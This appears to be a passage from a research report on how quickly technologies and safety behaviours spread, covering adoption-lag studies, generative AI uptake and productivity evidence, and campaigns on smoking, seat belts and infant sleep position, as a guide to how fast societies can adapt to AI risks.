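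Hybrid corn had advantages that few protective measures have. A farmer could see the gain in a single harvest and kept the profit. In the Corn Belt, salesmen who called at each farm sold almost 90% of the seed. Even so, Iowa farmers took 18 years from Jones's proposal to plant a tenth of their corn with hybrids, and Alabama farmers took 30. A hospital that learns to work without its computer network earns nothing extra until the network fails, so it has much less reason to hurry than those farmers had.

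### Why adoption follows an S-curve

One of economists' two main explanations for the S-shaped curve is that people learn from those who have already adopted the technology. For example, a farmer sees a neighbour's harvest and tries the same seed the next spring. This explanation matches the logistic formula.

The other explanation is that people differ in how much they stand to gain. As a product improves or gets cheaper, it becomes worth buying for more of them. If most people's gains are near the average, with a few much higher or lower, adoption will be slow at first, then fast, then slow again, even if people learn nothing from each other.

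How to speed up adoption depends on which explanation is right. Demonstrations and publicity help if people are waiting for evidence, but if the product isn't worth its price to them, it has to become better or cheaper. An S-curve alone cannot show which explanation is right. Griliches treated the curves as a summary, "perhaps somewhat more sophisticated than a simple average".

### Four decades from invention to arrival

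Later economists tried to measure the delay before such a curve takes off. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the delay varied widely. A 2008 draft of the paper reported an average of 47 years and a standard deviation of 39.

Few countries recorded when someone first used a telephone or a tractor, so the researchers had to infer the date from yearly totals, such as the number of telephones or the amount of electricity generated. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, such totals tend to rise steeply after a technology arrives and then level off towards a steady trend. The researchers assumed that this curve has the same shape in every country, so if one country's curve looked like another's moved 30 years to the right, they inferred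 that the technology had arrived there 30 years later.

In the version of the method that later studies use, the part of the curve that reveals the date has the form:

c × ln(t − T − D)

Here t is the current year, T is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so the bracket is the number of years since the technology arrived. The constant c is the same for all countries. This part of the curve grows at a rate of c divided by the years since arrival. If c is 1, it adds about 20% a year to the total five years after arrival and 5% a year after 20 years. Suppose, still assuming c is 1, that a country's telephones were growing at 10% a year in 1930 after the researchers removed the effects of income and the general trend. Telephones would then have arrived ten years earlier, in 1920, and because they were invented in 1876, the lag would be 44 years.

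Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, illustrate the result with two pairs of countries. Indonesia's adoption curve for steam and motor ships is 131 years behind Britain's, while Vietnam's curve for personal computers is only 11 years behind America's.

The assumption of a common shape is open to doubt, but it has held up in some tests. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in a later version of that paper, let the shape differ from country to country. In 94% of cases they could not reject the hypothesis that it was the same as in their reference countries, mainly the United States, Britain and France. Failure to reject is weak evidence where the data are noisy, but the lags they estimated without the assumption were also very close to the original ones.

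The most recent estimates come from three economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) | Country estimates kept, out of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
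| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 73 of 118 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 60 of 121 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 35 of 62 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 21 of 26 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 63 of 64 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 of 45 |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991 | 8 | 23 of 110 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 | 43 of 87 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 32 of 54 |

The averages of 45 and 41 years are not independent findings, because Fink and colleagues used essentially the same method and extended an older database that Comin and Hobijn had built. They rejected estimates that were too imprecise or that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, which left 57% of them. According to Comin and Mestieri, who applied a similar test, most implausible results come from countries without data for the curved part of the graph. The start date can't be estimated from the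 straight part alone.

The lags also depend on what counts as an invention. Fink and colleagues count from 1954 for solar power, when Bell Labs made a silicon solar cell, and from 1973 for electric cars, when General Motors showed a prototype. Adding the average lags gives an arrival date of about 2010 for both. For most of that time, households could not buy a solar panel or an electric car at a reasonable price, so the lags largely measure how long engineers and manufacturers took to make something worth adopting. Planners should allow for that wait if they are counting on a defence that nobody has built yet, but can leave out much of it for one already on sale, such as a phishing filter.

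### Is diffusion speeding up?

WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* describes "a striking acceleration" in how quickly technologies spread around the world. If that is right, average speeds from the past may be a poor guide to how fast societies can adapt now.

The main evidence comes from Fink and colleagues, who regressed each lag on the technology's invention date. Lags get about 1.1% shorter with each later year of invention, so they halve roughly every 62 years. For technologies invented after 1990, lags shrink by 5.7% a year and halve every 12 years.

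The second figure rests on very little evidence, because the only post-1990 technologies in the data are 2G, 3G and 4G, three generations of mobile network. They supply 90 of the estimates in the regression, and just 12 of those come from advanced economies. WIPO itself observes that technologies spread faster when they can use existing infrastructure, and a phone company that already has masts and customers can upgrade much more easily than a country can build its first railway.

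Fink and colleagues also measure the spread of mobile networks unusually generously, by counting everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. A company can bring a whole city within range by switching on its equipment, while residents may take years to buy handsets. By contrast, a car counts only once somebody has bought it.

Recent technologies also look faster because slow cases have not had time to appear. The 4G data end in 2023, 14 years after the first commercial network opened in Norway, so they cannot include a lag of 30 years. Spinning spindles date from 1779, and some of their lags exceed 170 years. The method also gives some impossible results for short lags. About a tenth of the 4G estimates that Fink and colleagues kept date the technology's arrival to about a year or more before its launch.

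Their abstract gives yet another figure, an average lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000. The data include only two such technologies, 3G with a lag of 7 years and 4G with a lag of 2, and their average weighted by number of countries is about 5 years. The abstract's figure is closer to the average for all technologies invented since 1950, which is about 17 years. If anything, the mistake understates the acceleration, but the corrected figure covers only two generations of mobile network.

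The older trend is much better supported. Among technologies invented before 1990, lags shrink by 0.92% for each later year of invention, so they halve every 75 years. That figure is based on 28 technologies and 1,147 country estimates. Comin and Hobijn also found that lags shrank throughout the two centuries their data cover, so the speed-up began long before computers. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) used a different measure and found that countries' levels of use converge three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones.

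A planner's forecast depends heavily on which trend it extends. For a technology invented in 2026, extending the pre-1990 trend gives a typical lag of about ten years, while extending the post-1990 trend gives about 15 months. WIPO's report cites ChatGPT, which had users in almost every country within days, but Fink and colleagues did not estimate a lag for generative AI.

The kind of technology matters more than these trends suggest. The table dates both electric cars and personal computers to 1973, but the average lag was 37 years for electric cars and 14 for personal computers. Some clean-energy technologies have also spread slowly. According to WIPO, nuclear power took 20 years to reach 1% of the market in France, and direct reduced iron, a cleaner way of making iron, took six decades to reach that share.

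Seeds allow a rough comparison between older and newer technologies. Iowa's research station first distributed its hybrid corn in commercial quantities in 1933, and on Griliches's fitted curve hybrids covered 80% of the state's corn land within six years. Some sixty years later, genetically modified corn took 12 years to reach the same share across the United States, according to WIPO. The comparison favours hybrid corn, because Iowa is a single state with excellent land and the later figure is for a whole country. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything now spreads several times faster.

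Government decisions can greatly affect how fast a technology spreads. Genetically modified cotton reached 80% of cotton land in 14 years in China, ten in the United States and five in South Africa. WIPO credits South Africa's speed partly to a simpler approval process. These times start when farmers are allowed to plant the crop, and getting from discovery to regulatory approval takes another 16.5 years on average.

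### Arrival and use

A technology can arrive in a country long before most people there use it, and the adoption lag measures only the wait for arrival. Economists also measure intensity of use, which reflects how many people or firms have taken up a technology and how much each uses it. On the graphs described above, the vertical distance between two countries' curves shows the difference in intensity. For ships, the gap between Britain and Indonesia is about 2.5-fold, after allowing for the size of each economy. For computers, the gap between the United States and Vietnam is about fivefold, even though computers reached Vietnam far sooner after their invention than ships reached Indonesia.

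Fink and colleagues report that developing economies use technologies at 53% of the intensity of advanced ones. The true figure is probably lower, because the average appears to include the advanced economies themselves, which supply 347 of the 1,275 estimates and average 100% by construction. Leaving them out gives about 43%, close to the 44% reported elsewhere in the paper. Either way, the shortfall is large and can last. Comin and Mestieri found that the gap in intensity of use between Western countries and the rest was wider for recent technologies than for those of 200 years ago, even as the gap in arrival dates narrowed. In their model, differences in how technologies spread account for three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between the two groups since 1820.

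Fink and colleagues see signs that the gap in use is now closing, but this evidence also comes from 2G, 3G and 4G. They put developing economies at 135% of the advanced level for 4G, but that figure measures signal coverage rather than how much people use it. Developing economies do not have the same lead in 5G. WIPO reports that 12% of Africans had access to 5G in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans.

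A 10–90 time is also less suited to describing how intensively people use a technology. The share of farms that own a tractor can't exceed 100%, but the number of tractors per farm has no fixed limit. Comin and colleagues found that a technology's spread no longer followed a logistic curve once they counted how much adopters used it.

The worldwide averages are too pessimistic for a plan that concerns only rich countries. WIPO reports that advanced economies have historically adopted technologies 20 to 80 years before the global average, although the gap has shrunk. But many AI risks cross borders. If criminals can attack a bank through a supplier in a poorer country, the bank's safety depends partly on how well that supplier uses its defences.

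### Technologies that never spread

All of these studies leave out failures. Comin and Mestieri started from a database of 104 technologies and kept 25 major ones with good data for both rich and poor countries, because their method needs long records. They state that they assume these 25 are representative of all technologies invented in the period. But technologies usually have long records in many countries because they succeeded. The data include cars and telephones but not airships or supersonic airliners. Hybrid corn was also one of the great successes of American farming.

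This survivor bias also keeps failures like the one in Los Molinas out of average adoption times, and it can make a new measure look much more likely to succeed than it is. Suppose that half of all protective measures never catch on, and that half of those that do catch on reach 90% of their users within ten years. Someone who studied only the successes would estimate a new measure's chance of reaching 90% within ten years at one in two, when the real chance is one in four. None of these datasets can provide the failure rate needed for that correction.

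## Does the fast uptake of AI show that societies now adapt faster?

Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, has clearly spread widely. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, about four times as many as ChatGPT had in December 2024. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users by late October, according to PPC Land. But even though a billion people took up this technology within four years, they may not take up defences against it as quickly, because most adaptation is much harder than trying a chatbot, which takes a few minutes and requires nobody else to change.

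### How many people and firms use AI

The Real-Time Population Survey covers generative AI use among a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter, and the St. Louis Federal Reserve publishes the results in its database, FRED. The share using generative AI rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). Over the same period, the share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33.3% to 45.2% (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*).

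Most people who use generative AI use it lightly. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used it for work in the past week, but it assisted with only 6.3% of all work hours, up from 4.1% in 2024 (FRED Blog, *Does generative AI save time at work?*).

A smaller share of firms than of workers report using AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used it in the previous two weeks. The share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, which raised the figure to 17.3%. By early October 2026 it had reached 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then reworded the question again because of an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence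 or SI" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first two surveys with the new wording gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name does not seem to have confused many businesses.

The gap between workers and firms arises partly because the Census figure counts a corner shop and a bank equally, and large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) put the share of firms using AI last winter at 18%, or 32% when larger employers were given more weight. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) suggests that firms also overlook employees who use AI on their own initiative. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product in September 2026, but its data come from the expense-card company Ramp, whose customers may be unusually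 keen on new software.

The comparable figures convert into 10–90 times, assuming that everyone will eventually adopt.

| Measure (United States) | Earlier share | Latest share | 10–90 time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults using generative AI | 44.6% (third quarter of 2024) | 61.8% (second quarter of 2026) | 11 years |
| Workers using it for their jobs | 33.3% (third quarter of 2024) | 45.2% (second quarter of 2026) | 15 years |
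| Firms using AI in any business function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (October 2026) | 9 years |

These speeds are surprisingly ordinary. American workers are taking up AI about as fast as Tennessee's farmers took up hybrid corn, over 13 years, and much more slowly than Iowa's farmers did. The 15-year estimate for workers is rough, because starting one quarter later, when the share dipped to 31.0%, would reduce it to 11 years. Assuming a ceiling of 80% would cut the estimate for all adults to about eight years.

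Use of generative AI grew far faster at first than it does now. To reach today's level at the current pace, a tenth of adults would have had to be using it in 2019, three years before ChatGPT existed. Many people therefore tried AI almost at once, and the rest have been following at a pace similar to that of older technologies.

### PCs and the internet at the same age

Bick and colleagues compared the uptake of generative AI with that of personal computers and the internet by copying the wording of old government surveys. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC went on sale, 25% of American workers used a computer at work. In late 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, 27% used generative AI at work. Outside work, 34% of people used AI, compared with only 5% who used a home computer in 1984. Internet use rose from 20% of the population in its second year to 60% in its seventh, a level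 that AI use passed after three and a half years.

By the time they published *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* in 2026, Bick and colleagues had raised their estimate of overall AI use in late 2024 from 39.6% to 45%. Their working paper had found that AI was spreading at work about as fast as PCs did, but the published version concludes that it was spreading faster. AI's lead over PCs at work is evidently small enough to depend on how the researchers process their data.

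The comparison also depends on which year we count as the start of each technology. Bick and colleagues count from the first mass-market product, choosing 1981 for the PC, 1995 for the internet and 2022 for generative AI. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT. Three popular home computers had gone on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make the PC look slower. The US government opened the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, but universities had already been using it for years. Generative AI also existed before 2022, and if we count from GPT-3 in 2020, it took about six years to reach 62% of adults. That is still slightly faster than the internet's seven years to 60%, but no longer twice as fast.

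The dates are therefore only roughly comparable, and the decisions people faced are even less so. A family in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine to use a PC at home, while a family in 2024 could open a free website on a phone it already owned. AI's lead over the PC in adoption outside work reflects this difference at least as much as any change in how readily people accept new technology.

Uptake also varies enormously between countries. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that in August 2025, Singapore used Anthropic's Claude 4.6 times as much as its share of the world's working-age population would suggest, while India used it 0.27 times as much and Nigeria 0.2 times. Claude is only one product, and people in poorer countries may prefer free rivals. Uptake is more even among programmers. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues,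 2026) estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that the country's lead over others is shrinking.

Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, found that AI skipped the slow start that PCs and mobile phones had. But for AI they counted everyone who speaks a language that some ready-to-use model covers, whether or not they have ever used it. When a company adds Bengali to a model, the count immediately rises by more than 200 million people. The finding therefore needs the same caution as the figures for 4G coverage.

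### How electric motors changed factories

By 1990, computers had been in offices for years, but economists could hardly find their effect on productivity. The economic historian Paul David argued that year in "The Dynamo and the Computer" that electricity's effect on productivity had once been just as disappointing. History News Network has a plain retelling.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to every machine, so all the machines stopped if the engine did. Builders stacked several floors around the engine to keep the machines close to it. Owners placed machines where the shaft could reach them, even if materials then had to travel back and forth across the building.

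Power stations were running in New York and London by 1881. At first, factory owners who switched to electricity often replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The engine was cleaner, but the factory was otherwise the same, and in 1900 a careful observer would have seen little sign that electricity was transforming industry. Some owners then gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft. Eventually they fitted a small motor to each machine and got rid of the shafts.

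They could rebuild the factory only after that. Machines no longer had to be close to an engine, so a plant could spread out on one floor, with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Workers could start and stop their own machines, so they made more decisions and needed more training. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the whole change to between 1880 and 1930 and concludes that energy savings mattered less than the extra output that factories got from the same workers and equipment. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) places the surge in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War, which was about four decades after the first power stations.

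Owners had good reasons to wait, because a working steam factory was too valuable to knock down and engineers had to learn by trial and error how to lay out a new one. The surge came only partly from the new layouts, since changes in the labour market and the boom of the 1920s also contributed. But a survey in 1900 would have counted a factory with one big motor in its basement as a user of electricity, even though its owner had made almost none of the changes that later brought gains.

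### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity dips after a major new technology arrives, then climbs above where it started. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make $10 million of goods a year, or $100,000 each. The firm buys an AI system and asks ten of them to spend a year reorganising the work around it. Output falls to $9 million. Statisticians count the ten workers' hours as an input but do not count a better-organised firm as an output, so measured productivity falls by 10%, to $90,000 a worker. If the new arrangement then lets all 100 workers produce 15% more than before, productivity rises to $115,000. The reorganisation was an investment, but it appears in the statistics as a fall in productivity followed by an unexplained rise.

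Computers seem to have followed this pattern. Firms that invested in them between the 1970s and the 1990s became more productive only if they also reorganised work, trained people in new skills and let more employees make decisions, according to research cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI for having small effects so far, but it is not evidence that large effects are coming, because a failed technology also begins with costs and no gains. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) asks whether generative AI will resemble the light bulb, whose boost to productivity growth faded once everyone had one, or the dynamo, which kept prompting further inventions. The paper considers generative AI's effect on productivity uncertain.

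### What programmers did with AI

Programmers adopted AI earlier and use it more heavily than almost anyone, and they leave detailed records of their work, so software is the best place to look for reorganisation already under way.

He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. The company paid for AI tools without limits. The developers reached the target in the tenth month, averaging 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The proposed changes also became larger, and extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

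The order had little immediate effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising with practice. The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Causation could run both ways, since productive people may also use AI more. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues put the gain from AI at about 1.5-fold, but two stricter methods gave much smaller estimates.

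With AI, developers' output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. This looks a lot like the trouble with putting electric motors into factories built for steam, although the newer projects also used more modern programming languages and tools.

The company also had to reorganise its checking. Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle, so the company handed much of the work to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on far fewer pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. This is reassuring, but that figure would not reflect a security hole that nobody has found yet. A big reorganisation can evidently happen within a year, but one that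 removes a safeguard sets adaptation back.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced AI's effects from writing software to using it. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI with similar developers a year earlier. Developers with the full range of AI tools saved 180% more batches of changes and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases, which are finished versions that others can install. Developers also published more new apps on four large marketplaces, but downloads and ratings showed no increase in how much people used new apps in the three months after launch.

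Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because they still have to review code and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. A value that low means more of one can hardly make up for a shortage of the other. If code and human effort matter equally (an assumption chosen here for simplicity), finished output is:

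Y = (0.5 × C^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

C is the amount of code and H the amount of human effort at the next stage, both relative to their levels before AI. The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If H stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. If the code doubles and AI can also double what gets done at the human stage, output doubles.

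The study covers public code and consumer apps, but much of the benefit could be in software that companies write for themselves. It also doesn't show whether the new apps are poor or people just haven't found them yet. Experiments would help, but they have become difficult to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that its latest trial gave an unreliable result, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to work without AI.

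### Productivity in the wider economy

AI's effects on the rest of the economy are smaller so far. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms were using AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's survey last winter, 95.7% of American firms said AI had not changed how many people they employed, and the rest were almost evenly split between increases and cuts.

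Workers report larger gains than executives do. They estimate that AI saves them 2.2% of all work hours, up from 1.6% in 2024. Bick and colleagues calculated that an earlier saving of 1.4% could raise productivity across the economy by 1.1%. The same ratio would now give about 1.7%, a large effect for a technology this young. But people are poor judges of time saved, and an employee who finishes a report an hour early may not produce anything else in that hour. In software, the data published with Daniotti and colleagues' study show an increase of only 3.6% in online code contributions.

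All of this fits both the early part of a J-curve and a technology with modest benefits. Neither reading supports the idea that fast uptake has already made economies reorganise quickly.

### Can AI get around the usual delays?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy even if its abilities keep improving. They expect that organisations will hold back where mistakes are dangerous and will need time to change how they work, and that regulators will slow them further.

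The evidence on safety mostly supports them. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026), by the economists behind the Real-Time Population Survey, compares workers' use of AI in each occupation with the use predicted from AI's abilities. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used it, compared with a predicted 61%. Use was also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and checking that documents comply with rules. Yet businesses in health care and social assistance report using AI slightly more than businesses in general, so caution seems to affect particular tasks more than whole industries. The software company's retreat from human review also shows that an organisation can relax its caution within months when it wants the output.

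The effect of regulation is harder to judge. Privacy rules probably help explain the result for medical secretaries, but the survey can't distinguish what the law forbids from what a careful employer would avoid anyway.

The two programmer studies strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor on organisation. Even with excellent tools and enthusiastic users, most of the extra code did not become extra software that people used. Appel and colleagues, who work for Anthropic and have no obvious reason to exaggerate obstacles to buying AI, also found that some firms may need to make costly changes to their data before AI can do complex work.

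Those who expect faster change reply that AI differs from the dynamo because it runs on computers and phones that people already own, and anyone who can type or speak can use it. Appel and colleagues give both reasons for its rapid uptake. People did already have the devices, which explains why so many tried AI so soon, but this removes only the delay before first use. A hospital with a computer on every desk still has to decide who checks an AI's advice and who is responsible when the advice is wrong.

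The evidence gives less support to the claim that AI needs little training. Workers who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, and the St. Louis Fed's economists suspect that learning where it helps takes a lot of effort. At most 70% of the people who perform any given occupational task use AI for it. At the software company, too, most of the gain came from practice.

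One reply is that AI could do the reorganising itself. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might speed up its own spread by doing the work of the skilled workers who once figured out how to use new technologies. Electric motors couldn't help redesign the factories that used them, but today's AI can at least draft the plan, rewrite the old software and train the staff. If it can also take over the stages where people are now the bottleneck, the limit in Demirer and colleagues' formula disappears.

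There is already some evidence for this, since AI took over most code review at one company in under a year. But Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose by only 30%, even though their study included AI agents that complete whole tasks without supervision. They found no extra gain among AI users after any of three major model launches, though their estimates were imprecise. Their data end in April 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. AI as capable as a Superhuman AI Researcher may not need four decades to reorganise an office, but it would be rash to plan on its doing so in a few months, because people would still have to trust it, give it authority over their colleagues and settle who loses a job.

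Experts' forecasts do not settle whether societies now adapt faster. In a survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for AI that outperforms humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, attribute the later date partly to the time needed to deploy AI in the economy. However, respondents were told to consider whether machines could do every job, not whether employers would adopt them. The 69-year gap is therefore better evidence of how wording affects forecasts than of how fast AI will spread.

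### Slow spread and early misuse

If AI spread slowly, a government could watch the first firms that replace their accountants before deciding how to help other accountants, but misuse takes only a few early users. If one in a million of OpenAI's weekly users wanted to run a fraud, that would be 1,200 people. The delays that slow a hospital would also affect them less, because a fraud gang has no compliance department, no twelve-year-old code to protect and no patients to harm by mistake. A gang still has to find people to move the stolen money, and bottlenecks like this will limit some crimes. But it can practise until it is as skilled as the heaviest users at the software company, and it may need to succeed only once.

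At the pace of the past year, it would take until 2033 for nine in ten American firms to be using AI. Slow adoption can make misuse more dangerous, because defenders may be among the slow adopters.

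## How quickly have health and safety campaigns changed behaviour?

Some defences against AI misuse depend on what ordinary people do, such as phoning their son back before sending money to a caller who sounds like him. Surveys have tracked how far past public health campaigns changed people's habits. Americans have been giving up cigarettes for sixty years and some still smoke, while most British drivers who did not already wear a seat belt started within about a month.

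### Smoking in the United States

In 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States published studies showing that people with lung cancer were far more likely than other patients to be smokers. In 1954, tobacco companies ran an advertisement in hundreds of American newspapers disputing the evidence and promising to fund more research. The Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesperson on public health, did not issue a report blaming cigarettes for lung cancer until 1964.

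Policies then came one at a time. Cigarette packets have carried a health warning since 1966, and Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio starting in 1971. States began to restrict smoking in public places during the 1970s. Smoking ended on nearly all domestic flights in 1990, and in 2009 Congress raised the federal tax on a packet from 39 cents to $1.01.

According to the American Cancer Society's *Cigarette Smoking*, 42.4% of American adults smoked in 1965. *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults* (Agaku, 2026) reports that 9.9% did in 2024. The smoking rate took about forty years to halve. Over the full 59 years, the odds of being a smoker fell by a factor of 6.7, from 42.4:57.6 to 9.9:90.1. Dividing the natural logarithm of 6.7, which is 1.90, by 59 gives a rate of 0.032, or a fall in the odds of about 3.2% a year. Dividing 4.39 by that rate gives a 10–90 time of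 about 136 years, ten times as long as Tennessee's farmers took to switch to hybrid corn. Smokers never made up 90% of American adults, so this figure is useful only for comparison with faster changes.

The smoking rate among US adults has fallen faster recently. It was 10.8% in 2023, and *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026) gives a preliminary figure of 9.1% for 2025. The odds of smoking fell by about 9% a year over those two years, which implies a 10–90 time of 46 years. The US would meet the government's 2030 target of 6.1% on time at the recent pace, but not until around 2038 at the long-run pace. Two years of survey data, each with a margin of error of about half a point, are too few to show which pace will last.

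Addiction is one reason smoking has declined slowly. Three-quarters of American smokers smoke every day, and Agaku's figures imply that these daily smokers average about 14 cigarettes a day. Someone who wants to stop has to resist the urge repeatedly for months. Cigarette companies also tried to keep their customers, and still spend billions of dollars doing so, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026).

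Smoking fell both because smokers quit and because fewer young people started. In 1965, about 56% of adults had ever been smokers, and a quarter of those had quit. By 2018, about 36% had ever been smokers, and 62% of those had quit. The smoking rate would have fallen to about 27% if only the share who had ever been smokers had changed, and to about 21% if only the share of those who had quit had changed. Quitting therefore contributed somewhat more, although this calculation slightly overstates its share because smokers die younger than people who have quit.

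When fewer young people start smoking, the full effect on the overall smoking rate takes a lifetime to appear. In 2024, 3.4% of people aged 18 to 24 smoked, compared with 13.3% of those aged 45 to 64. Even if no teenager ever smoked again, there would be middle-aged smokers for decades. Some young people have also switched to e-cigarettes instead of avoiding nicotine, and 14.8% of the younger group used them.

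It is hard to say which policy reduced smoking the most. Fortune (2026) credits taxes, price rises, smoking bans, education campaigns and a change in what people consider acceptable in public, and these overlapped for decades. In England, researchers compared monthly smoking rates with the amount of government advertising on television and found that the advertising accounted for about 13.5% of the fall in smoking during the 2000s.

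### Seat belts

Persuasion did very little to increase seat belt use in the United States, even though putting on a belt takes a couple of seconds and doesn't require overcoming an addiction. According to Science Serving Society, the share of Americans who wore belts stayed at about 14% from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s. In one experiment, researchers showed television messages about belts to households on one cable network but not on another. They then observed drivers from both groups on the road and found no difference in belt use.

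Seat belt use started to rise when states made it compulsory. The first law, New York's, took effect around the start of 1985, and nine other places followed within the year. Over those twelve months, national use rose from 15% to 23%, according to MMWR, the weekly bulletin of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Occupant Protection* (2013), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts use at 58% in 1994 and 75% in 2002. According to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), use first passed 90% in 2016 and has barely changed since, reaching 91.3% in 2025. Starting from the 14% in 1983 given in IIHS's *Seat belts*, the 10–90 time is about 36 years.

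Americans took that long partly because each state had to pass its own law, and voters in four states repealed theirs. Many of the laws were also weak. In 15 states, police can still fine an unbelted adult only after stopping the car for another reason. Belt use in states with weak laws or none is now only about three percentage points lower than in other states, a gap that could be due to chance, so most people there apparently wear belts without much threat of a fine.

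Years of voluntary campaigns in Britain had never got more than about 40% of drivers to wear seat belts. A single national seat belt law then took effect on the last day of January 1983. Figures that a minister gave to the UK Parliament show that 53% of drivers wore belts that January and 93% in February. The formula gives a 10–90 time of under two months. The rate was still about 95% two years later.

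The two months don't include the time it took to pass the law, which Parliament had failed to do 11 times, according to Harding (2018). Not every law works so well, either. When Britain made seat belts compulsory for adults in the back seat in 1991, use there jumped from 10% to 40%.

A high rate of adoption can also obscure how much danger remains among people who haven't changed their behaviour. About 9% of Americans in front seats don't wear seat belts, but they made up 39.7% of the front-seat occupants killed in daytime crashes in 2024. People who don't wear seat belts also tend to drive more dangerously. A fraud defence could have a similar problem if the people slowest to learn it are also most likely to believe a convincing caller.

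### Putting babies to sleep on their backs

American parents were much faster to change how they put their babies to bed, and no law required it. In 1992, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to place babies on their backs or sides, because stomach sleeping raises the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS). A national campaign called Back to Sleep followed in 1994. *Factors associated with the transition to nonprone sleep positions of infants* (1998) reports that, in annual surveys of about 1,000 caregivers, the share who placed babies on their stomachs fell from 70% in 1992 to 24% in 1996.

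The odds that a baby slept off its stomach rose 7.4-fold in four years, a growth rate of 0.5 a year and a 10–90 time of 8.8 years. But half of the babies moved off their stomachs were put on their sides, which doctors later advised against. The share sleeping on their backs rose only from 13% to 35%, a 10–90 time of 14 years. SIDS deaths fell by about 38% between 1992 and 1996. They have fallen by 71% over three decades, although Sleep Review notes that part of the decline comes from doctors attributing such deaths to other causes.

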